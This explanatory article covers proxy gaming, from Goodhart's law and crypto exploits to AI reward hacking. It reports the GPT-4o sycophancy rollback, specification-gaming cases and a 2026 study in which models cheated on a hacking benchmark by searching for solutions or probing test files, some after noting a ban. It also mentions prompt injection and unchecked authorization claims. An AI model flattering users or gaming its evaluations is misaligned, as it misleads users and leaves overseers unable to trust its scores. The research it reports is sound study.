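# Gaming of AI Systems and Their Reward and Evaluation Signals

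## How AI systems are scored and who can influence the score

Developers use scores to train, test and compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A score may come from an automatic test, a person who rates an answer, or another AI model that acts as judge. It nearly always stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the answer is true or whether a program will still work next month. The *goal* is what the designers want, and the *proxy* is the measurable stand-in that they score or optimise. Gaming means raising one's result on the proxy without serving the goal. AI systems game the scores that developers set for them, and people game the scores and decisions that AI systems produce.

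### Why developers use proxies

Ordinary data work often relies on proxies. A website counts clicks to learn what readers like, a school system uses pupils' test scores to identify good teachers, and a city counts arrests to measure crime. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives these examples and a less obvious one from medicine. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for the items in a patient's electronic record that best predict a later stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, which make no sense as risk factors. The records showed who had a billing code for a stroke, not who had had one, and a code appears only after somebody has gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received the diagnosis. The model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

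Measuring the goal itself is usually too expensive or too slow. Human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. No one has a simple formula for truthfulness or safety. Training makes measurement harder still because each of a very large number of attempts needs a score, and no company can pay an expert to spend an afternoon on each one.

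Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as $\Delta = r^{*} - \tilde{r}$, where $r^{*}$ is the value of an output to its developers and $\tilde{r}$ is its proxy score. A gap is harmful when the proxy ranks a worse answer above a better one, because a system that optimises the proxy will then move towards the worse answer. If the proxy instead scored every answer two points too high, the best answer would still rank first and the gap would do no harm.

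### One assistant, from training to release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its assistant ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the signals at each stage in unusual detail.

Developers take a base model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The rating is called the *reward*. In a game, the reward is often easy to choose, since a win can count for the system and a loss against it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with language models, whose desired behaviour is hard to express as a single number.

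Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round the difficulty by asking people to compare instead of asking them for a formula. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate language model, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to give each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. In the standard version, equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of choices will go to the leader. The assistant then trains against the reward model, not against people. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the reason, which is cost: people judge a sample and the reward model judges the rest. What training maximises is

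$$\text{average reward-model score} \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance from a reference model}$$

The reference model is typically the assistant before this stage, and β scales the penalty on the new version for diverging from it. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the new version's answers and retrain the reward model on them.

Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge, and for mathematics or programming they can use a checker that compares the final answer or runs tests. Wang and colleagues argue that these options change the proxy gap, the difference between what the reward measures and what developers want, but don't close it. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into the reward, and a checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

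To score answers, OpenAI combines many signals: whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. For the April update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

OpenAI then tested the new version on its own benchmarks for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking, which lets developers compare models. OpenAI describes its benchmarks as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". It also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and habits, while experienced staff chatted with the model.

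OpenAI released a version of GPT‑4o that had done well on benchmarks and with trial users, even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The model turned out to flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and urge impulsive acts. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the model on the 28th. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later post-mortem suggests that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI offered this as an early assessment, without an experiment separating the ratings from the other changes, so their share of the blame remains uncertain. The failure in testing is easier to establish, because no test required for launch measured sycophancy,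 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The explanation doesn't require anyone to have cheated, since users can rate answers sincerely and still favour the agreeable ones.

### Leaderboards and rules in use

Outside parties also score models after release. One of the most prominent *leaderboards*, or public rankings of models, is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where volunteers chat with models, compare the answers and vote. In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall list with 1527 points, seven more than another Gemini model, and only two points separated seventh place from tenth. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, cautions that blind votes reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability.

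In daily use, the assistant also has to judge its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, but automatic filters block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users can get Mythos, which has looser filters. The goal is to keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. Filters can't observe intentions, only the conversation, and Anthropic accepts that they will block some harmless requests too. The model's own judgement is a further safeguard, but Anthropic found that the new model accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Users without authorization may therefore get help just by confidently claiming to have it.

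### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists ran into the same problem with monetary statistics. In the early 1970s, central banks set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and swings in house prices could explain some of the breakdown. They could not so easily explain why it seemed worst for the very measures the banks had chosen as targets, a pattern that struck the British economist Charles Goodhart.

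At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The entry suggests that a pattern can collapse because people under a target have a reason to adjust their behaviour to meet it, and because the authorities have a reason to show success and may ignore manipulation they notice.

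Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than the original and stronger, since Goodhart had claimed only a tendency.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view of social statistics in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Both effects appeared in English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky recount that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff, made patients wait in queues of ambulances,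 and put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. By the official figures, 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had.

Machine learning puts unusual pressure on a proxy, because training consists of choosing a measure and optimising a system to score well on it. Early in training, a higher score tends to go with better answers. Later, according to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation drives the system towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's own training data, where superficial features come to dominate the score. Sometimes the pressure comes from another party with its own aims, a form of Goodhart's law that researchers call adversarial Goodhart.

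### Three parties who can exploit a proxy

The system being optimised has the most direct influence on its score. Its reward shapes it after each round of attempts, and in programming tasks it may also be able to read the tests. It can change its answers and, if it has tools, also files, tests and logs. Gaming the score requires no malice, because training makes whatever scored well more likely. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward, passing only the visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which the tests run, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It also cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, at 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family on one benchmark, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of such training.

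Some systems also reason about how their outputs will be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports this tendency, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a clearer example. The model reran unchanged code in the hope of a lucky measurement and described the tactic in almost those words in its working notes.

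Users and the people an AI system judges usually know less about the scoring. They see the system's decisions and sometimes a published rule, and they can often try again until something works. They control their own data, such as an essay, a rating, a job application or a claim about who they are. They stand to gain a better grade, a larger audience, a refund or an answer that the rules forbid. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-marking software, used in at least 22 US states when they wrote, that scored mainly features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. It gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words. The evidence on real candidates is less direct. The software gave essays from students in mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, possibly because the students had memorised passages, but the difference in marks alone cannot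 show that.

Competing developers benefit when a rival loses its place in the rankings, since a higher place brings them customers and prestige. They can see the public rankings and any published benchmark questions, and they choose what to train on and which version to enter. The margins can be tiny. IT之家 reported that when Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered Arena's list in November 2026, it took third place from Meta's Muse Wonder by 1513 points to 1511.

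Rivals also include opposing agents, which may be opponents in a board game, bargainers in a negotiation or attackers on the internet. They can watch how a system responds and change their own moves or the material the system reads. In prompt injection, for instance, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent will follow them instead of its user's. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable to this than its predecessor, though additional safeguards closed the gap in practice.

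Most signals lie within reach of more than one party:

| Signal | Who can reach it | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The system in training | A coding model passes the visible tests without fixing the program |
| Human ratings and reward model | The system in training; users who rate answers | An assistant learns to flatter because people rate agreeable answers highly |
| Benchmark | The system under test; competing developers | A developer trains its model on the test questions |
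| Public leaderboard | Voters; competing developers | Supporters of one model vote for it whatever it answers |
| Automatic grade or ranking | The people it judges | A student pads an essay with long words |
| Rules an assistant enforces | Users; outsiders who plant text | A user claims a permission that the assistant cannot check |

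## What counts as gaming

A student who pads an essay with long words to get a higher grade from marking software is gaming the software. Another student might write the same essay only because they like long words. They would get the same undeserved grade, but most people would hesitate to call that gaming. A definition of gaming should explain this difference and also work for AI systems, which may have no thoughts about marking.

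Four conditions do most of the work:

1. Somebody uses a proxy to stand in for a goal.
2. A party does something that raises its result on the proxy.
3. What the party does fails to serve the goal, or harms it, compared with what it would otherwise have done.
4. The result rises because of the gap between the proxy and the goal. An assessor who could observe the goal directly would give no credit for the action.

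Honest improvement fails the third condition. A student who learns to argue more clearly gets a better mark and deserves it. But much real behaviour mixes improvement with gaming. Suppose a writing course raises her mark by ten points, but a careful human reader would put the improvement at four. It would be unfair to call the whole course gaming, so the conditions are better applied to each lesson separately. The lesson on replacing "use" with "utilise" would then count as gaming, and the one on building an argument as improvement. Researchers in strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects can change their data by spending effort or money, draw this distinction formally by asking whether what a person changes is a cause of the quality being judged.

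### Intent and broken rules

The definition of gaming can't require a plan, even though the phrase "gaming the system" usually suggests one. It is often unclear whether an AI system in training has plans at all, and GPT-4o needed no plan to flatter users, a behavior their ratings seem to have encouraged. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna also leaves out intent, defining specification gaming as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

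If we drop intent from the definition without replacing it, every marking error would count as gaming, including one that favours a student who just likes long words. The padder, by contrast, uses long words because they raise his mark. A trained system's habits can meet the same test if it has them because they scored well in training. A student whose mark is doubled by a software fault isn't gaming, unless she works out what triggered the fault and does it again in her next essay.

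Gaming doesn't require breaking a rule. For years, many websites demanded a capital letter, a digit and a symbol in every password, as a proxy for a password that is hard to guess. Many people complied by putting the capital at the start and a 1 and an exclamation mark at the end. Attackers know this habit and try such passwords early, so people who game the rule this way leave their own accounts exposed. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised websites to drop such requirements and instead check new passwords against lists of common and stolen ones.

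Cheating, fraud and attacks describe how someone got a result, and each can overlap with gaming. Cheating is breaking a rule of the contest, as when a student carries notes into a closed-book exam. Fraud is obtaining money or property by deceiving someone about something that matters. An attack is taking, changing or disabling something without permission. Knocking a website offline is an attack but not gaming, because it involves no proxy.

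Tampering with a recorded score is harder to classify, but it makes more sense to treat the score as the proxy and count the tampering as gaming that may also be an attack. If a student steals a teacher's password and changes her own mark, one could object that she hasn't gamed the exam, because a perfect exam would have been just as exposed. The school does need better security rather than better questions. But the distinction between gaming and attack is difficult to apply to AI systems. A coding agent that rewrites its own tests may be using the same permission to edit files that it needs for the job, and training rewards whatever result the tests produce.

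### Exams, search results and emissions tests

Examiners publish past papers, and nobody thinks students cheat by working through them. Doing so can itself help students learn. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) reports that students who read a passage and then practised recalling it remembered 56% of it a week later, against 42% for those who reread it instead. Another student may use past papers to work out which topics rarely come up, and skip them. That raises the expected mark for each hour of work but leaves the student knowing less of the subject. Whether using past papers counts as gaming therefore depends on how students use them, and an examiner can't tell that from the marks alone.

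Search engine optimisation, the work of getting websites to appear higher in search results, has the same mixture. Google wants to show people useful pages, and it estimates usefulness partly from links, since people tend to link to pages worth reading. A shop that makes its site faster and its page titles clearer is helping searchers, but buying links only makes its pages look more useful. *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (David Segal, *New York Times*, 2011) describes how the American department store J. C. Penney came top of Google's results for "living room furniture" and many other phrases, with the help of paid links on thousands of unrelated pages. After Segal took his findings to Google, the store fell to 68th place for that phrase within two hours. Penney denied having authorised the links. It does sell furniture, so the harm to any one searcher was small, but the links still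 meet the third condition because they gave no evidence that its sofas were better than another shop's.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the clearest of these cases. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The software ran the full emission controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's readings were accurate, but Volkswagen exploited the assumption that a car behaves on the road as it does in the laboratory. Testers of AI models face the same problem when a model can recognise a test. Volkswagen also broke an explicit rule against such devices and lied to regulators about them. In 2017 it pleaded guilty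 to criminal charges in the United States and paid a criminal fine of 2.8 billion dollars.

Carmakers could also game emissions tests legally, without a hidden program or a lie, by tuning cars to exploit loopholes in the test procedure. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the road tests behind Volkswagen's exposure, compared official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions of new cars in Europe. Real-world emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015, and the group attributed much of the growth in this gap to carmakers' use of such loopholes.

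### Two trades that the code allowed

Mango Markets was a trading platform that ran as a program on a blockchain. Users could borrow against their holdings, up to a limit the program calculated from market prices. The price was a proxy for what lenders could recover if a borrower defaulted. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the platform's token, then used his inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million in cryptocurrency from other users. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with the token's holders.

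Eisenberg argued that the code allowed what he did, and called it a legal trading strategy that used a flaw in the platform's design. In 2024 a jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation, in what the Justice Department described as the first open-market manipulation case involving cryptocurrency. A year later the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge reasoned that Mango Markets had no terms of service and that nothing at trial showed that its "borrow" function carried a duty to repay. He also reasoned that Eisenberg had said nothing false about his collateral, because the platform measured its value automatically.

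In an appeal brief of 22 December 2025, prosecutors replied that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. Fraud, they argued, doesn't require a written contract. They also saw nothing special about the technology, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and the people who ran Mango Markets could pause their program, as they did once they noticed what Eisenberg was doing.

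The defence has a further limit. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Eisenberg's conduct also affected the price of MNGO on other platforms, and that the court judged that part by its effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango Markets' code allowed.

Whatever the appeal court decides, the trades were gaming, because Eisenberg raised the measured value of his collateral without raising what lenders could hope to get for it. The judge's point about the automatic measurement explains why this need not be fraud. A program can read a market price correctly even when that price no longer reflects what lenders could get for the collateral, so a borrower can game the measurement without making a false statement to anyone.

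The second case is more complicated because the targets were exploiting other people. Trading bots on Ethereum, another blockchain, watch for pending trades. When a bot detects a large purchase, it buys first, lets the purchase push up the price, and sells immediately afterwards. The original buyer pays more than they would have without the bot. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from such bots in 12 seconds.

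The brothers ran validators, which check transactions and add them to the ledger in batches. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, in which an intermediary called a relay hides a batch's contents until the validator signs for it. The signature stands in for a commitment to publish the batch unchanged. The brothers offered purchases as bait, and the bots placed orders to buy first. The brothers then sent the relay a signature that prosecutors later called invalid, which led it to reveal the bots' orders. They switched their own purchases to sales, leaving the bots with tokens worth far less than the bots had paid. The brothers gamed two proxies, the pending purchases that the bots took as a sign of a real buyer and the signature that the relay took as a sign that the validator was bound.

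Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes in 2024. A jury failed to agree in 2025, and only one alleged victim ever came forward (Pearl, 2026, *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*). At a later hearing, prosecutors called both the switched trades and the invalid signature deceptions (DL News, *Court dispatch*). James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, answered that the bait trades made no promise about the order of transactions in a batch, and cited Eisenberg's acquittal. Prosecutors also relied on the "honest validator" theory, which holds that anyone who acts as a validator in effect claims to follow the network's rules honestly. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, filed a brief against this theory. Its director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, worried that the government could use the theory to impose its own code of conduct on validators.

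Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. She held that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. The signed data contained false entries, but Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that these did not affect how the relay behaved and so were not material. Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but she described Ethereum in her ruling as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). She also compared the case with Eisenberg's, whose acquittal still stood.

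Neither ruling is a general licence. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke some law that prosecutors had not invoked. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she also said the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against them. Volkswagen was subject to such rules and had made false statements to a regulator, which explains the different legal results better than any difference in the gaming itself. Other defendants are trying similar arguments. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that in July 2026 a man accused of stealing $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance told a Manhattan judge that he had done nothing malicious with its code.

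### When gaming may be justified

The brothers argued that their trade was legitimate. Gaming is easier to excuse when the rule itself is mistaken or unfair. The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), treat gaming as a series of moves and countermoves between the people who make automated decisions and the people subject to them. They judge these moves by their effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. They find that the effects are mixed and that some gaming improves decisions.

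Job applications show that gaming isn't always wrong. For *Whitened Résumés* (2016), Sonia Kang and colleagues sent 1,600 invented applications to employers in the United States. About 25% of the applications from supposed Black candidates drew a response when the names and activities on them gave no hint of race, compared with 10% when they did. Suppose an employer wants the best candidate, but its screening wrongly marks Black applicants down. A Black applicant who hides her race moves her score closer to the truth. This serves the employer's goal, so the third condition fails and she isn't gaming. If the employer's real goal is to keep Black applicants out, all four conditions hold and she is gaming the employer, but she is fully justified because that goal doesn't deserve to succeed.

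Powerful parties also get to decide what to call gaming. *Rethinking Gaming* (2019) draws on Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork with search optimisation consultants in the United Kingdom. The consultants had a strong reason to adapt their clients' sites to Google's ranking but risked a penalty if they adapted them too much, and the boundary between good and bad optimisation kept shifting. Ziewitz argues that the search engine's operators create these moral ambiguities and leave the consultants to cope with them. Platform workers who coordinate to raise their own pay can similarly complain that one side wrote the rule. This is a good reason to distrust the label when it comes from the owner of a ranking, but the label can still have substance, since paid links fail to help searchers whatever Google calls them.

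The main argument against gaming is that it usually harms someone else. If a university has a hundred places, every padded essay that wins one displaces a student who wrote plainly. If all the applicants pad, the ranking may not change, but everyone will have spent time padding and the examiners will have learned less about each applicant. Assessors tend to respond with more checks or more secrecy, which honest people also have to put up with. Gaming can also favour people with money. A large shop can hire consultants to buy links, which pushes a better shop with no budget down the search results.

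This argument applies to the trading cases too. The money Eisenberg borrowed came from other users of Mango Markets, who had done nothing to him. The Peraire-Buenos took theirs from bots that had been profiting at ordinary traders' expense, but none of it went back to those traders. The flaw could also have come to light without anyone losing $25 million. According to Toon, the brothers disclosed a different exploit soon after the trade, under the name "Low Carb Crusader", so they knew how to report one.

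### The definition and its open cases

The word "gaming" is most useful as a description that leaves blame as a separate question, since some gaming is justified and some is legal. From here on, raising one's result on a proxy without serving the goal counts as gaming only if it meets two conditions. The behaviour must occur because it raises the result, whether a person planned it or training produced it, and the gain must come from the gap between the proxy and the goal.

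The definition leaves some cases open. It assumes that someone can say what the goal is and whose it is. Lenders on Mango Markets clearly wanted loans they could recover, but Ethereum's many designers and users want different things from it. A bot's owner and an ordinary trader could disagree about whether the brothers harmed any goal that should count. Exam practice that teaches a little but raises the mark a lot also can't be clearly classified unless someone can separate the two effects.

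It is often hard to tell whether an AI system behaves a certain way because that behavior was rewarded. A model may flatter users because raters rewarded flattery or because it had already learned the habit from its training text, and its answers look the same either way. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model before and after the rating-based training, or change the reward and see whether the flattery goes away.

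## AI systems that exploit their own objectives

An AI system can meet its objective as written without doing what its designers intended. Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called this *specification gaming* in 2020. When the objective is a training reward, researchers usually call it *reward hacking*. Krakovna also keeps a public list of cases, many of which other researchers sent in.

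### Three cases from Krakovna's list

In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and ahead of its rivals, but they used the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for getting around it. The system steered into a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

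In an older case from electronics, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolutionary search in 2002 to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. In evolutionary search, a program tries many arrangements of components, scores each one, and builds new arrangements from the best. Here the score depended on the signal at the circuit's output. One successful circuit worked as a radio receiver, picking up signals from the oscillators in nearby computers instead of generating its own. It would have failed without computers nearby.

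In 2017 OpenAI tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Grasping is hard to write down as a formula, so OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips, and the robot was rewarded for what the model predicted people would approve of on camera. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. OpenAI dealt with this by adding lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

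The boat's reward is an obvious mistake in hindsight, and a reward for distance along the course would have prevented this particular trick. The circuit is more troubling because few engineers would think to specify that it must not be a radio. The list can't be used to estimate how often optimised systems game their objectives, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth submitting.

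### When one reward is hackable relative to another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can optimise a proxy without any risk of this. They call a system's way of choosing actions a *policy*, written $\pi$, and write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that the policy earns on average. Let $J_1$ measure the true reward, which is what the designer wants, and $J_2$ the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

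$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A system that moves from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves its proxy score but makes things worse for the designer. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, it can raise its score only by cleaning more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward. Neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true reward can't fall, and this proxy is safe even though it ignores a room. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the second result at 2.

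Rewarding every room but getting the values slightly wrong can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each room, but the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most. These rewards are unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3, they become hackable, because the robot gets 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, even though the attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 together.

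The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it stops being safe if the robot can follow a *stochastic* policy, which can leave the choice to chance. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and only when a coin lands heads. On average, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, which scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that switches from the second policy to the first raises its proxy score by 0.5 and lowers its value to the owner by 0.5.

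Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason lies in how average reward adds up:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. By adjusting its action probabilities, a system can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment permits. The total for each reward changes linearly with the frequencies, so unless both totals increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

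Considering only a finite list of policies can make a useful unhackable proxy possible. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible does not, since small shifts in every direction remain possible among them, and neither does considering only policies with almost no randomness. Skalse and colleagues state that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions, requiring that the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one line. This is needed because, with only two policies that the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with that ranking or reverse it, so it can't be both different from the true reward and safe.

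The 2026 paper also covers systems that learn inside a model of their environment. One agent that was supposed to dodge fireballs in a simulated game found ways of moving that stopped the simulation from producing them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for this kind of exploitation, but has no matching guarantee for finite lists.

### What the theorem implies for training

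The theorem means that a designer can't write a simple reward for a narrow task and be certain that increasing that reward will never do harm. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and the theorem doesn't show that training will lead to a harmful increase in the reward, or that the harm will be large.

Part of the gap comes from how strict the definition is. It treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it includes reversals that training is very unlikely to reach. The paper's example is a robot learning to wash dishes that could in principle solve climate change instead, earning a low proxy score and an enormous true reward. That possibility makes the two rewards hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to arrive at that policy while learning to wash dishes.

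The theorem also assumes a finite environment and a set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one of its members. Some infinite sets that don't meet this second condition allow a safe proxy, and others don't. A language model's policies probably don't meet it, because the model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are texts it might have to respond to. So the theorem gives reason for caution about language models but probably doesn't strictly apply to them.

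*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition under which almost every proxy fails is too restrictive to be useful. It instead requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a policy the designer already has. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the existing one. This definition is closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing an update. But checking for reward hacking in this sense requires some measurement of the true reward, and developers use proxies because that measurement is hard to get.

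Skalse and colleagues still conclude that developers should limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should treat a model trained against a learned reward as a candidate to validate before deployment. RLHF's penalty for moving away from a reference model is one such limit. Whether these precautions work is an empirical question.

### Cheating rates in 2026

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, gives the most detailed count of cheating. It tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each puzzle, the model has to exploit a weakness in a practice system to obtain a hidden string of text, called a flag. Obtaining the flag is meant to show that the model can find and exploit the weakness. Models had half an hour, programming tools and web search,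 and many of the puzzles have published solutions.

Each model tried every puzzle once under each of three instructions, for 1,518 runs in all. An AI judge read every transcript, a program searched for suspicious patterns, the judge reconsidered cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled what remained. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a run as cheating if the model looked for a published solution or took the answer from the test's files, even if the attempt failed. They dropped 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without doing anything.

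| Instruction about cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes | Cheated passes | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 78 | 132 |
| Solve it legitimately (21 models) | 18.6% | 204 | 30 | 174 |
| Detailed bans, monitoring, automatic failure | 8.5% | 185 | 11 | 174 |

Without an instruction, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two without cheating, which inflated its score fivefold. Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it in about 0.3% of logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their wider definition of cheating and partly to their baseline, which contained no warning that might have suppressed it.

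In the baseline, nobody had told the models not to search for solutions, and the test gave them a search tool. A person asked to find a flag and given a web browser might reasonably look it up, so there is good reason not to treat the 37.1% as evidence of dishonesty. But this doesn't make the scores more accurate, and the excuse doesn't apply under the stricter instructions. In seven runs under the strictest instructions, a model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then searched anyway.

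Models solved more puzzles without cheating when the instructions forbade it, which suggests that some had looked up answers they could have worked out. Without such an instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, eight of them cleanly. It solved 20 cleanly when the prompt asked for a legitimate solution, and 14 under the strictest wording. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that differences of up to four puzzles could be due to chance.

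The reason the strictest instruction worked so well is less clear. Besides listing what was forbidden, it told models that someone was monitoring the test and that a flag obtained by cheating would count as a failure. This would reduce cheating in a model optimizing only for a pass as well as in one following the designers' intentions. Some of the cheating also moved from the web to the test's own files. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which models probed those files rose from 15 to 20, and seven of the models that probed them had not done so before. Preventing access is more reliable where it is possible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks without internet access and found that hardening the test environment cut exploits by 87.7%.

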